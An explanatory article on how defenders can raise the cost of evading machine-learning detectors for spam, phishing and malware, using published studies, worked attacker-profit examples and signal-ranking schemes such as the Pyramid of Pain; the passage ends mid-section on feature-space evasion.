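# Raising the cost of evading machine-learning detectors

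## How learned detectors and attackers adapt to each other

A learned detector is a program that separates harmful items from legitimate ones, using patterns an algorithm has extracted from labelled examples of both. Email services use these detectors to catch spam, antivirus companies to catch malware (software written to damage or spy on a computer), and browsers to catch phishing, in which a fake message or page tricks people into giving up a password. Social networks use them to find fake accounts, game companies to find cheats, and AI companies to spot people who want dangerous help from a model. In all these settings, attackers can react. For example, a spammer who finds that messages aren't arriving will change them and send them again.

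*Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser and Garriott, 2021), a survey for a Georgetown University research centre, dates the arrival of machine learning in spam filtering to the early 2000s. Before then, mail services blocked known bad senders and any message containing a word from a hand-kept list, such as "free", and often blocked legitimate mail too. To build the first learned filters, engineers collected a large body of email, labelled each message as spam or legitimate, split the messages into words, and calculated for each word the probability that a message containing it was spam. The filter then combined the probabilities of the words in a new message into one risk score. Later filters also use technical details from the message header and recognise whole phrases, but they are based on the same procedure.

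Most machine learning has no opponent. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes a system that screened every action on Facebook, running about 25 billion checks a day, and contrasts it with web search. People who search want the ranking to improve, while phishers try to hide the patterns that the classifier needs. Evading a detector means changing an attack so that it gets through and still does harm. If evasion is easy, an excellent record against last month's attacks is of little use, and a less accurate detector that is harder to evade may protect people better, though it is harder to determine how often this is the case.

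### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector's raw output is usually a number. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from a machine-learning course, uses the example of a spam filter that gives each email a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the email is spam. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter moves every email that scores above it into the spam folder. If one email scores 0.99 and another 0.51, a threshold of 0.5 catches both, and a threshold of 0.95 catches only the first.

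A detector can wrongly flag a legitimate item, such as a job offer sent to the spam folder (a false positive), or wrongly pass a harmful one (a false negative). Raising the threshold for flagging generally reduces false positives but adds false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. With a threshold of 0.9999, a spam filter would hardly ever misfile a legitimate email, but it would let a lot of spam through.

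Google warns against settling on a threshold of 0.5 when one kind of error is worse than the other, or when harmful items are rare, as when only 0.01% of emails are spam. At that rate, a million emails would include 100 spam messages. A filter that caught 99 of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would put about 10,000 legitimate emails in the spam folder, roughly a hundred for each spam message caught. Its accuracy, the share of all its decisions that are right, would still be 99%. A filter that flagged nothing would be more accurate, at 99.99%. For this reason practitioners usually report precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the detector flags).

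### Why a test set describes past attacks

Engineers estimate these figures by holding back some labelled examples, running the detector on them and counting the errors. The estimate applies to next month's items only to the extent that they resemble the held-back ones.

Malware detectors perform worse on malware newer than their training data. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a public benchmark of 3.2 million files that first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024 on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. The first 52 weeks of files form the training set and the last 12 form the test set. A random split would hide the drop in performance by mixing files from the same weeks into both sets. The benchmark includes an equal number of files from every week to help researchers study how fast performance falls.

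Even splitting the data by date can make a detector look better than it is. Twelve malware families account for 34% of the malicious files in the benchmark's training and test sets. Another 75 families with ten or more files each appear in the test period but not in the training data. They contribute only 2,709 files, under 1% of the malicious test files, so a detector could miss every one of them and lose less than one percentage point of recall.

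The benchmark's labels may also misclassify the most successful evasions as legitimate software. Joyce and colleagues collected a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product missed at first, and that enough products flagged at least 30 days later to earn a malicious label. (This count doesn't give an evasion rate, because they gathered as many such files as they could from all 64 weeks but capped the number of ordinary files.) Since the labels come from the products' verdicts, a malicious file that every product still misses at the later scan is labeled benign. A detector that caught such a file would be scored as making a false positive.

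Musser and Garriott report a similar weakness in network intrusion detection. Systems that look for known attacks tend to be fast and raise few false alarms, but they offer little protection against new attacks. Musser and Garriott put most classifiers trained on labelled past attacks in the same group. The alternative is to model normal behaviour and flag whatever departs from it. In theory this catches attacks that nobody has seen before, but it raises many false alarms in practice, and normal behaviour can change overnight, as many businesses found in 2020 when millions of employees began working from home. Many organisations use this approach only as a supplement.

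### Detection content

Eventually a new attack gets through, and the defender has to ship an update to stop it. This update, called detection content, can be a retrained model, a rule, a blocklist entry or a signature.

A retrained model is the learned detector fitted again to data that include the new attack. A blocklist entry is much smaller. It might be the network address of a server known to send spam, and the mail service then refuses everything from that server. A rule states a condition and a response. Musser and Garriott give the example of a rule that raises an alert whenever a machine on the network tries to contact a website that known malware uses.

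Rules and models often work together. Stein and colleagues give a rule that Facebook could apply to every private message. It sends a message to the spam folder if the message contains at least one link, a model named "fakers" scores above 0.41, and a second model, for bad links, scores above 0.74. The two models are dated 15 and 14 March 2011, which gives some idea of how often such content can change. An analyst could tighten the rule without retraining either model.

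A signature is a specific sequence of bytes or text taken from a malicious file. Antivirus products relied on long lists of signatures until malware writers turned to polymorphic code, which changes its form each time it spreads. Musser and Garriott cite estimates that up to 94% of malicious programs had polymorphic traits in 2018, so a signature taken from one copy may not match the next. Learned detectors catch more of these programs because they pick up features that the copies share. They also make evasion harder, since the malware writer now has to change more than the surface of the file.

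### The adversarial cycle

Stein and colleagues describe the contest as a loop of four phases, which they call the adversarial cycle.

| Phase | What happens | Who controls it | What ends it | The defender wants it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The attack runs and the defender has not noticed | Attacker | The defender notices | Short |
| Detect | The defender knows of the attack and prepares a response | Attacker | Detection content takes effect | Short |
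| Defense | The response makes the attack ineffective | Defender | The attacker realises this | Long |
| Mutate | The attacker reworks the attack | Defender | A new version gets through | Long |

In the column on control, the side in control depends on whether the attack is succeeding, not on who is doing the work. The attacker has control during Detect because phishing messages keep arriving while the defender trains a model, limited only by the attacker's own resources and the site's general rate limits. The defender has control during Mutate because few or no messages arrive while the attacker looks for a way round the new model.

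The phases correspond to quantities that a defender can try to measure. The length of the Attack phase is the time to notice. The length of the Detect phase is the release time, which runs from noticing an attack to having detection content in force against it. These two phases make up the open window, during which the attack runs unhindered. This is a simplification, because a defender may deploy a rough model early and a better one later, which closes the window gradually. The length of the Mutate phase is the retooling time, and what the attacker spends during it is the retooling cost.

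Stein and colleagues chart one phishing attack hour by hour, showing what happens on a social network when the Attack phase is long. The phisher used a small set of stolen accounts to send messages linking to a fake page. Some recipients typed in their passwords, and the phisher used their accounts to send more messages. Within a couple of hours the volume was growing exponentially. The system detected the attack in the eighth hour and responded at once, and the number of messages fell as owners regained their accounts. Because each hour of the Attack phase supplied accounts for the next, the later hours did the most damage.

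Defenders want to shorten the Attack and Detect phases and lengthen Defense and Mutate. User reports and the detection of unusual patterns shorten Attack, and faster tools shorten Detect. At Facebook, engineers once had to write, review and test code and push it to thousands of machines to add a new signal, so the company built a small programming language that let analysts load signals while the system ran. Hiding the response lengthens Defense, and relying on signals that are hard for attackers to change lengthens Mutate. Stein and colleagues aim to destroy attacks "by making them unprofitable", which means that an attacker must earn less in the open window than retooling costs. They therefore argue that a fast response can be worth more than a precise one.

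### How Facebook's phishers changed their methods

The paper's main example starts with phishers who took over ordinary accounts and messaged hundreds of the owners' friends. The messages had predictable subject lines and went out in bulk, so Facebook could filter them fairly easily by text and volume.

The phishers responded by disguising the text with punctuation, formatting tags and images, and by spreading their messages over more of the site's channels. Facebook then stopped depending on the words. It used reports from people who had marked messages as spam, treated the disguises themselves as a warning sign, and looked at IP addresses, which identify where on the internet a connection comes from. The IP addresses proved effective, and to get past them the phishers had to send from botnets (networks of hijacked computers under remote control) and proxies (intermediary machines that hide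 a sender's true address). Stein and colleagues write that this attack was destroyed and that similar ones happen all the time.

*Protecting the Graph*, a talk (Stein, 2011), includes a slide on disguised phishing that reads, "Domains & URLs are cheap. Text is cheaper!" Rewording a message costs almost nothing and a new web address costs a little, but to make thousands of connections from different places, an attacker must hijack machines or pay for access to them.

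This is a company's account of its own defences. It gives no price for a botnet and no count of phishers who gave up, so the rise in phishers' costs is a reasonable inference from what they had to acquire. The paper also shows how the advantage can wear off. Facebook's earlier classifiers for stolen accounts relied heavily on IP addresses and on the distance between one login and the next, and attackers began logging in through proxies and botnets. A phisher who already has a botnet for one purpose can presumably use it for another, so the second evasion costs much less than the first. The IP address doesn't help against malware on the victim's own computer, because attacker and victim share it.

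### Work factor

Security engineers have long compared the effort needed to get round a mechanism with the resources of the likely attacker. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included this comparison, called "work factor", in a 1975 tutorial on protecting information in computers, as an idea already familiar from physical security. A password of four letters from a 26-letter alphabet, for example, may be adequate against someone typing guesses by hand, but a computer making a million guesses a second could try all 456,976 combinations in less than half a second.

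Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that the idea of work factor transferred well to computers. In a review of their principles, Smith (2012) explains that attackers in the 1970s often got in by finding a flaw, and no one could calculate how long that would take as they could for guessing a password. Smith writes that most analysts had accepted work factor by 2012, but the calculations for different kinds of weakness often still could not be compared directly. For example, guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server both work by trial and error, but they take very different amounts of effort.

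It is hard to measure how difficult a learned detector is to evade, because the defender has to compare an afternoon of rewording with the price of a botnet and know which of these resources the attacker already has. According to Stein's talk, Facebook's attackers have far more labour than the company, as well as hijacked machines and stocks of fake accounts, so a defence that stops a lone amateur may not stop an established group. Defenders do have an advantage here that they lack with passwords, because an attacker has to guess a password only once but may have to evade a detector afresh each time new detection content comes into force.

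None of this applies to people who are not trying to evade anything. Chain letters on Facebook reached between 1% and 5% of all user communication within minutes, yet approximate text matching worked well against them. Stein and colleagues attribute this mainly to chain letters not being adversarial in the way phishing is. For that sort of problem, accuracy on past examples is a sensible guide. A filter that blocked every message would be impossible to evade but useless, so any detector has to keep its false positives tolerable for legitimate users before the cost of evading it counts in its favour.

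## Calculating whether evasion pays

Once a detector starts blocking an attack, the attacker has to decide whether the attack is worth reworking. For attackers who want money, this is a calculation involving a few quantities. A defender who can estimate those quantities can judge which of two detectors would leave the attacker worse off.

Suppose an attacker makes n attempts an hour, for example by sending n phishing messages. Each attempt costs c, a share p of the attempts gets past the detector, and each success is worth v. An average attempt then brings in pv and costs c, so it earns pv − c. The attack runs for the open window of T hours, which gives nT attempts. Before that, the attacker had to spend the retooling cost, K, on finding a version that gets through. The profit from one round of the adversarial cycle is therefore:

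nT(pv − c) − K

A round also takes time. If retooling takes M hours, the round lasts T + M hours, and the profit per hour is:

(nT(pv − c) − K) / (T + M)

Profit per hour is a better guide to what an attacker will do than profit per round, because the attacker can start another round as soon as one ends. Repeating a one-day round that makes $1,000 earns more in a week than a single week-long round that makes $3,000.

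This picture is simplified, because real rounds differ, retooling sometimes fails, and a disguise can make the attack less valuable. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) point out that a spammer won't alter an email so much that it stops helping to sell the product. Such a disguise would lower v even if it raised p.

### An example with two detectors

All the numbers in this example are invented. An attacker makes 1,000 attempts an hour at 3 cents each, and each success is worth 50 cents. Detector A blocks 99% of known attacks, but the attacker can rework the attack to get past it for $200 and two hours' work. Detector B blocks 95%, but reworking the attack to get past it takes $5,000 and 72 hours. Against either detector, 60% of the reworked attempts succeed, and the defender needs 24 hours to notice the new version and block it.

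While the window is open, the attacker earns 0.6 × $0.50 − $0.03 = $0.27 per attempt. At 1,000 attempts an hour, that is $270 an hour, or $6,480 over 24 hours. The rest of the calculation depends on how much retooling costs and how long it takes.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known attacks that it blocks | 99% | 95% |
| Retooling cost | $200 | $5,000 |
| Retooling time | 2 hours | 72 hours |
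| Attacker's profit per round | $6,280 | $1,480 |
| Length of a round | 26 hours | 96 hours |
| Attacker's profit per hour | $242 | $15 |
| Successful attempts per hour, averaged over the round | 554 | 150 |

An attacker facing A earns about sixteen times as much, and succeeds nearly four times as often, as one facing the other detector. A test on past attacks would still rank A higher, because it misses only a fifth as many of them.

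The accuracy figures don't affect the calculation because the attacker does better to send nothing while retooling than to keep sending the old attack. An attempt pays only if its chance of success is greater than c/v, which here is 6%. Against A, 1% of the old attempts get through, so the attacker loses $25 per 1,000 attempts. Against B, 5% get through, and the loss is $5 per 1,000.

This depends on the cost of an attempt. If sending a message cost a tenth of a cent, the old attack would be profitable against both detectors, earning $4 an hour against A and $24 against B, so B's lower accuracy would start to matter. B would still be the better detector overall, because the attacker would earn about $41 an hour against it and $269 against A. Accuracy on past attacks therefore has to be high enough to make the old attack unprofitable, or nearly so, but improving it further has little effect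 on this attacker.

A higher retooling cost protects users only if it makes the attacker give up or attack less, while a longer retooling time protects them even if the attacker carries on. If getting past a detector cost $5,000 but took only two hours, the attacker's profit would fall to $57 an hour, but there would still be 554 successes an hour, so users would be no better off than with A. If it cost $200 and took 72 hours, the attacker would make $65 an hour, but successes would fall to 150 an hour.

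Delay is easier to avoid, because an attacker with enough staff can prepare the next version while the current one is still running. If the new version is always ready in time, M is effectively zero, and the attacker gets 600 successes an hour against either detector. The profit is then $262 an hour against A and $62 against B. According to Stein, Facebook's attackers had far more labour than the company did, so a defender shouldn't assume that attackers will wait for one version to fail before preparing the next.

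### Fixed costs and costs per attempt

The attacker pays a fixed retooling cost once per round, however many messages go out. Over the 24,000 attempts in the example, B's $5,000 comes to about 21 cents an attempt and A's $200 to less than one cent. An attacker ten times as large would spread B's cost over 240,000 attempts, at about 2 cents each. Fixed costs therefore affect small attackers most and may matter little to large ones.

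If the defender could force attackers to use a new account or address for every message, the cost per attempt, c, would rise by the same amount for all of them, however many messages they sent. To make the attack unprofitable by that alone, the defender would have to raise c from 3 cents to about 29 cents with detector A, but only to about 9 cents with detector B. The two kinds of cost add up, so a measure that is too weak by itself can be enough when combined with a detector that is expensive to evade.

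Some costs fall in between, such as the price of a botnet that serves several attacks. If the attacker already has a botnet, K includes only the additional cost of the next round.

In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) similarly split an attacker's costs into initial and ongoing ones, as part of a game between an attacker and a defender. Initial costs include gathering information about the target, training a stand-in copy of its model, and paying for hardware and staff. Ongoing costs grow with the number of attacks and include computing time and any fee the model's owner charges for each prediction. The game also includes a penalty for a failed attack, since the defender may learn from it how to catch the next one.

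With these terms, an attempt is worth making only if its success rate exceeds

(ongoing cost + penalty for failure) / (reward + penalty for failure)

Without a penalty, the required success rate is c/v, which is 6% in the example above. If each failed attempt cost the attacker another 10 cents, perhaps because the defender closed the account that made it, the required rate would rise to about 22%.

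But in this game the attacker incurs the initial costs whether or not they attack, so those costs can't affect the decision. That assumption is reasonable for someone who already has the tools, but it poorly describes an attacker who is deciding whether to retool. Under it, A and B would look equally attractive as long as both passed 60% of the new attempts. Samsinger and colleagues say people might dispute this assumption, as well as the assumption that the defender's choices don't change the attacker's ongoing costs.

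### Bulk attackers and attackers after valuable targets

If a success is worth $50 instead of 50 cents and the rest of the example stays the same, the attacker earns almost $30,000 an hour while the window is open and recovers the $5,000 that B costs to evade in about ten minutes. The original attacker, who earns $270 an hour, needs about eighteen and a half hours (the break-even window) to recover the same amount.

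The old attack is now profitable too, because an attempt is worth making at any success rate above 0.06%. The attacker therefore keeps using it while preparing the new one. It brings in $2,470 an hour against B, which is 95% accurate, and $470 an hour against A, which is 99% accurate. The lower accuracy is worth $2,000 an hour to this attacker and means more harm to the people targeted.

B still allows fewer successes, about 188 an hour against 555 for A, because retooling takes so long. But an attacker can pay to shorten that time. The 50-cent attacker would pay at most about $555 per round to cut B's retooling time from 72 hours to 36, while the $50 attacker would pay up to about $246,000. With that much money, an attacker can hire more people or buy a working method from someone else, so it would be unwise to treat the 72 hours as a fixed property of the detector.

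Whether evasion pays depends more on earnings per hour, n(pv − c), than on the value of a single success. Few attackers have 1,000 valuable targets an hour. One who makes ten attempts an hour on targets worth $50 each would need almost 17 hours to recover B's retooling cost, about as long as the bulk spammer. The attackers hardest to deter have either many valuable targets or a few extremely valuable ones, such as a company's payment system.

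Samsinger and colleagues derive the same limit from their formula. When the reward is far larger than the ongoing costs and failures go unpunished, the required success rate is close to zero, and a rational attacker will attack if there is any chance of success. They think this is usually the case. That may be right for image classifiers, where an attempt takes only a little computing time, but the bulk spammer in the example needs a 6% success rate even before paying for retooling.

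Raising the retooling cost won't do much against an attacker like this. The defender has to reduce how many attempts succeed or how much each success yields. For example, a bank can delay large transfers to new recipients so that a stolen password is worth less.

### Working out the attacker's best response

A defender who knows what each disguise costs can, in principle, predict which one an attacker will choose. Dalvi and colleagues did this for a word-based spam filter. A spammer whose message scores above the filter's threshold can lower the score by adding or replacing words, and each change has a cost. The spammer looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost that brings the score under the threshold, and sends the altered message only if that cost is less than the gain from getting through.

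The filter can then run the same calculation. For each incoming message, it finds the original spam messages for which this one would be the cheapest disguise and adds up their probabilities. The higher the total, the more suspicious it considers the message.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They gave the spammer 20 units of value for each message that got through and subtracted one unit for each added word. The figures below are for the setting that treated wrongly flagging a legitimate message as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

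| | Spam missed, out of 481 | Legitimate messages flagged, out of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, spam with added words | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, spam with added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, spam with synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, spam with synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The ordinary filter went from missing a fifth of the spam to missing all of it. The adversary-aware filter fully reversed that loss when the spammer could only add words. It also made fewer mistakes on legitimate mail, because spammers rarely send unaltered messages in this setting, so a message that looks like unaltered spam is more likely to be legitimate.

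These are impressive numbers, but the filter was given the exact cost to the spammer of each change, and Dalvi and colleagues chose those costs themselves. They assumed complete information on both sides, and a spammer who doesn't realise that the filter is anticipating the disguise. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic for attackers, and it is no easier for a defender to satisfy. The model also includes a cost for each message (c above) but no one-time cost of working out a disguise (K), whereas a real spammer can work out a disguise once and use it on a million messages.

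When the spammer and the filter kept responding to each other, the result did not stabilize. The spammer added innocent-looking words, and the retrained filter stopped counting them as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammer dropped them. Few of them then appeared in spam, so the next filter counted them as signs of legitimate mail again. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels, at least when the spammer could only add words and treated each new filter as an ordinary one.

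Dalvi and colleagues also leave out the time in which an attacker can profit before being caught, since their filter judges a message before it does any harm. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) lets the attacker keep the reward even after detection. Its example is malicious apps, which may earn money from purchases, advertising or stolen data before the store removes them. Detection takes away the attacker's chance to profit from further attacks.

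They conclude that the defender should flag behaviour according to how much it would earn an attacker, and should vary the threshold at random. The attacker then does best by imitating normal users, but only in the most profitable patterns of behaviour. This is useful for defenders who usually ask only whether an item resembles past attacks, because behaviour that would be very profitable for an attacker deserves more scrutiny even if it looks fairly ordinary. The defender must, however, know what each kind of behaviour would earn and how often normal users do the same thing.

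### Deterrence and the critical detection rate

A detector can also deter people by raising their chance of being caught. In *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security*, Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2002) study a company that protects its network with an intrusion detection system, which raises an alarm when it detects suspicious activity. Some users are dishonest and choose whether to hack the network. The company can inspect any user's records by hand, but this is expensive and doesn't always reveal an intrusion. A hacker gets a fixed benefit and faces a penalty if the company finds out. The penalty includes prosecution and humiliation, and increases with the damage the hacker does.

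Suppose the company inspects every alarm and nothing else. The chance of catching a hacker is then the detection rate multiplied by the chance that an inspection succeeds. Hacking stops being worthwhile when this chance, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the benefit. This gives a critical detection rate:

benefit to the hacker / (chance that an inspection succeeds × penalty)

In an invented example, hacking brings a benefit of $600, the penalty is $1,000, and an inspection succeeds 80% of the time, so the critical rate is 75%. Five percent of users are dishonest, and the detector raises a false alarm on 5% of users who do nothing wrong. An inspection costs 1% of what the company can expect to save by inspecting an actual hacker. Without a detector, 20% of the dishonest users hack in equilibrium. With a detector that catches 80% of intrusions, which is above the critical rate, the share falls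 to 1.3%. With one that catches 70%, which is below it, the share rises to 62%.

The increase happens because, when the detector is below the critical rate, inspecting every alarm isn't enough to deter hackers. The company must also inspect some users who set off no alarm. Those users are mostly innocent, because the detector has already flagged many of the hackers, so in equilibrium hacking rises until inspecting them is worthwhile. Above the critical rate, the company can ignore users who set off no alarm and needn't inspect every alarm either.

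The 2002 paper attributes a detector's value to both better detection and stronger deterrence. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (2005), a journal article by the same authors, attributes the positive value to deterrence rather than to improved detection as such. It also finds that a company that sets its detector optimally for the hackers it faces never does worse than it would without one.

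It would be rash to take the jump from 1.3% to 62% literally, because it depends on both sides knowing the detection rate, the penalty and each other's costs, and responding exactly to each other. Samsinger and colleagues' game has similar finely balanced outcomes. They doubt that real opponents would reach such outcomes, and note that a small change on either side would disrupt them.

The penalty is another difficulty. Cavusoglu and colleagues had in mind hackers who act from curiosity, pride or a wish for peer approval, and who may fear prosecution. A spammer in another country may have almost nothing to fear. If the penalty is small enough, the critical rate is above 100%, and no detector can deter the spammer through fear of punishment. The defender then has to rely on making the attack unprofitable.

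### When a harder target isn't worth its price

Making a model harder to fool can make it worse at its ordinary work. Most research on this uses image classifiers, which can mistake one object for another when someone makes tiny changes to a picture. A common defence, adversarial training, includes such altered pictures in the training data. Samsinger and colleagues cite a model whose accuracy on a standard test of small, unaltered photographs fell from 95.2% to 87.3% after adversarial training.

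Whether this is a good exchange depends on how many of the pictures are attacks. If a share ρ of them is, the share that a model gets right is

(1 − ρ) × accuracy on ordinary pictures + ρ × accuracy on attacked pictures

The undefended model is better when ρ is small and the defended one when ρ is large. They are equal when ρ = L/(L + G), where L is the accuracy the defense loses on ordinary pictures and G is the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. For this model, the crossing point is about 17%. Since L is 7.9 points, that implies G is roughly 40 points. In another set of published results, the undefended model was best when ρ was below about 10%, a lightly defended one between 10% and 30%, and a more heavily defended one above 30%.

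Samsinger and colleagues suggest that attackers may realistically control as little as 1% of the inputs, in which case a rational defender would use the undefended model even knowing that the attacker will attack. But they assume that all errors are equally bad. If letting an attack through were 100 times as harmful as misjudging an ordinary input, the crossing point in the first example would fall from 17% to about 0.2%. For a spam filter, missing an attack might be the less harmful error, since losing a legitimate email is usually worse than receiving one more advertisement. The rule behind the 17% can still be used for spam or malware, but the crossing point has to be recalculated with the right weights.

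Adversarial training may also be unnecessary. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that current methods are expensive and reduce accuracy, and that other design choices may remove the risk. Detector B's high retooling cost in the example above could come from the signals it uses, without any adversarial training.

Researchers often test defences against the strongest attack available, but an attacker who pays for each attempt may prefer a weaker, cheaper one. In the earlier example, a method that succeeded 60% of the time and cost 3 cents an attempt earned 27 cents. One that succeeded 90% of the time but cost 20 cents would earn 25 cents.

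Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues (2024), in *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, found the same pattern with measured computing costs. They collected 300 data points by combining three model designs, two training methods and many variations of four attacks, then calculated how rational attackers and defenders would behave over a wide range of costs and rewards. Attacks that other researchers had dismissed as too weak to matter turned out to be sensible choices, including some that apply one ready-made change to every picture and others that stop after only a few steps of optimisation. They also concluded that a rational defender would reveal as little as possible about its systems.

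Their costs are for computing, which is a small part of what a phisher or malware writer spends. The general point should still apply, since it requires only that attackers care about profit.

### The defender's own costs

A detector that is expensive to evade may also be expensive to run. *Beyond the Hype* (Bridges, Oesch and colleagues, 2020) added up the costs of four commercial malware detectors for an organisation considering buying one. Two of the tools ran on each computer, one using signatures and the other machine learning. The other two used machine learning to inspect files crossing the network. The "static" tool examined a file without running it, while the "dynamic" tool ran it in an isolated environment and monitored its behaviour. On a closed test network, the researchers sent each tool 2,554 malicious files and 982 harmless ones.

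They counted the purchase, the subscription and eight hours of upkeep a month, and then assigned a cost to each outcome:

- An alert costs about $70, for an hour of an analyst's time.
- If the alert is correct, responding to the incident costs another $280.
- Damage from an attack starts at zero and rises with time, reaching half of its maximum of $2,000 after 15 minutes.
- A malicious file that the tool misses does the full $2,000 of damage.

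A correct alert costs about $350 if it comes within seconds and about $1,350 if it comes after 15 minutes. The averages were scaled up to 125,000 files a year, 1.16% of them malicious, to represent a network of about 1,000 machines.

| Tool | Share of malicious files caught | Estimated cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures, on each computer | 34% | $2.10 million |
| Machine learning, static, on the network | 55% | $2.18 million |
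| Machine learning, dynamic, on the network | 54% | $2.28 million |
| Machine learning, on each computer | 34% | $2.39 million |
| No detector | 0% | $2.94 million |
| Imaginary perfect detector | 100% | $0.55 million |

The signature tool came out cheapest, although it caught far fewer files than the two network tools. It raised no false alarms, and its subscription was the lowest at $8,000 a year. The dynamic tool was accurate but took 17 minutes on average to raise an alert, by which time an attack would have done more than half of its damage.

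The ranking depends on the maximum damage an attack can do. Below about $300, having no detector is cheapest, because responding costs more than the attack. Between about $300 and $2,300 the signature tool is cheapest, and above that the static network tool is. The researchers estimated wages, the damage curve and the other inputs themselves, and one security team manager reviewed the estimates and found them reasonable.

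The ranking also changes with the kind of malware. The test included 403 malicious programs that the researchers had made themselves, so no vendor could have seen them. The signature tool caught 3.5% of these, and the machine-learning tool on each computer caught 49%. Bridges and colleagues recalculated the costs assuming that new or unusually well-hidden files do much more damage. Under that assumption, the machine-learning detectors save a substantial amount if more than a couple of per cent of malicious files are of this kind.

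But attackers have some control over that percentage, which is an input to the calculation. An organisation that buys the signature tool because new malware is rare gives attackers a reason to make more of it. Bridges and colleagues didn't include this reaction, so their figures describe a detector's cost on the day of purchase better than its cost a year later.

They also treat a late alert as nearly worthless. With their figures, finding an attack after about 28 minutes costs more than never finding it, since the organisation pays for the response on top of most of the damage. This overlooks that a defender who has noticed the attack can prepare detection content for the next machine and the next victim, which closes the open window earlier.

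Combining the two sides of the calculation corrects for this. The attacker's side gives the number of successes to expect after the attacker has adapted, and the defender's side gives their cost. In the example, detector B prevented about 404 successes an hour compared with A. If each success did $2 of damage, again an invented figure, B would save $808 an hour. A becomes the better choice if B's extra running costs and extra mistakes cost more than that. If an analyst had to look at every alert, at about $70 each, twelve more false alarms an hour would cancel the saving.

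## Choosing signals that are expensive to change

How much retooling costs an attacker depends largely on which signals the detector uses. A signal, or feature, is anything the detector measures about an item, such as a word in a message, the age of an account or the country a login comes from. Engineers normally choose signals by how much they improve accuracy on past examples, but Stein and colleagues warn against fitting a model too closely to superficial signals that attackers can easily change.

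### The Pyramid of Pain

The best-known ranking comes from Bianco (2013), in *The Pyramid of Pain*, a blog post for people who defend networks against intruders. David Bianco orders the clues an intruder leaves by how much trouble it causes the intruder when the defender starts acting on them. From the cheapest to the most expensive, they are:

| Clue | What the intruder has to do once the defender blocks it |
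|---|---|
| File hash (a fingerprint computed from a file's contents) | Change any part of the file, however trivial |
| IP address | Switch to another address, which some intruders do all the time anyway |
| Domain name | Register, pay for and host a new name, then wait up to a day or two for it to work everywhere |
| Traces on the network or the computer, such as an oddly spelled browser name | Work out which trace gave the tool away, then reconfigure or rebuild it |
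| Tool | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures (the intruder's way of working) | Learn new ways of working, or give up |

The ranking rests on Bianco's reasoning as a practitioner. He gives no prices or times apart from the delay for a new domain, and he cites no intruder who gave up. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a detailed report on a hacking group it called APT1, and Bianco noticed that defenders were discussing its long list of domain names but paying little attention to an appendix on how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved. The idea has lasted despite the lack of measurements. In *Summiting the Pyramid*, a post for a research centre that published its own method under that name in 2023, Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024) repeat the principle that detection higher up the pyramid is harder for the adversary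 to evade, and add that it should also be accurate.

The order depends on the attack. Bianco ranks domain names as harder to change than IP addresses, but *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reverses the order for spam and phishing, because registering a name is cheaper than renting and maintaining a server. An intruder may need only one address to connect from, whereas a spammer needs servers that stay online despite complaints, and a phisher logging in to thousands of stolen accounts needs many addresses. Defenders therefore have to rank signals for their own attackers.

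### Ranking a detector's own signals

Chen and colleagues suggest considering five things for each signal:

- **Money.** A change may require the attacker to buy or rent something.
- **Function.** The attack may need the thing the detector measures. A website that secretly mines cryptocurrency on its visitors' computers can't easily do without the mining function.
- **Suspicion.** A change may make the attacker more conspicuous. A spammer who sends more tweets than 99% of users is easy to find by other means.
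- **Direction.** Raising a value and lowering it can cost very different amounts. Removing Microsoft's digital signature from a program is easy, but adding one to malware is hard.
- **Starting point.** Disguising a harmful item may cost more or less than hiding harm inside a legitimate one.

Ranked by how hard they are to change, wording and file hashes come near the bottom and infrastructure in the middle. Account history can rank higher because it takes time to build up. Stein and colleagues note that fake accounts on Facebook are younger on average than real ones, since the company keeps finding and deleting them. Attackers who can't succeed with fake accounts use stolen ones, which already have trusting friends. Attackers value stolen accounts more and use them more carefully.

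Behaviour that an attack can't work without is among the hardest signals for an attacker to change. When malware on a victim's computer spread through Facebook, it had to send messages to the victim's friends. Facebook looked for people who sent many messages that a basic classifier flagged as suspicious and that friends marked as spam. Stein and colleagues reported that this kind of user feedback was the most effective defence they had found against malware. Attackers can file false reports, so Facebook tracked each reporter's reputation and limited how many reports counted.

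In *Machine Learning and Dimensions and stuff*, a post to a security mailing list, Kolesnikov (2014) points out that an attacker who plans to stay hidden in a network for months has time to learn what normal activity looks like and imitate it. An attacker who finishes within minutes has less opportunity and less reason to do so.

### Changing the numbers and changing the real thing

A detector works on a list of numbers computed from a program or an account. DREBIN, a research detector for Android malware, records thousands of details as 1s or 0s, such as whether an app requests a certain permission or contains a certain web address. Much research on evasion only changes these numbers, but a real attacker needs an app that still installs, runs and does harm.

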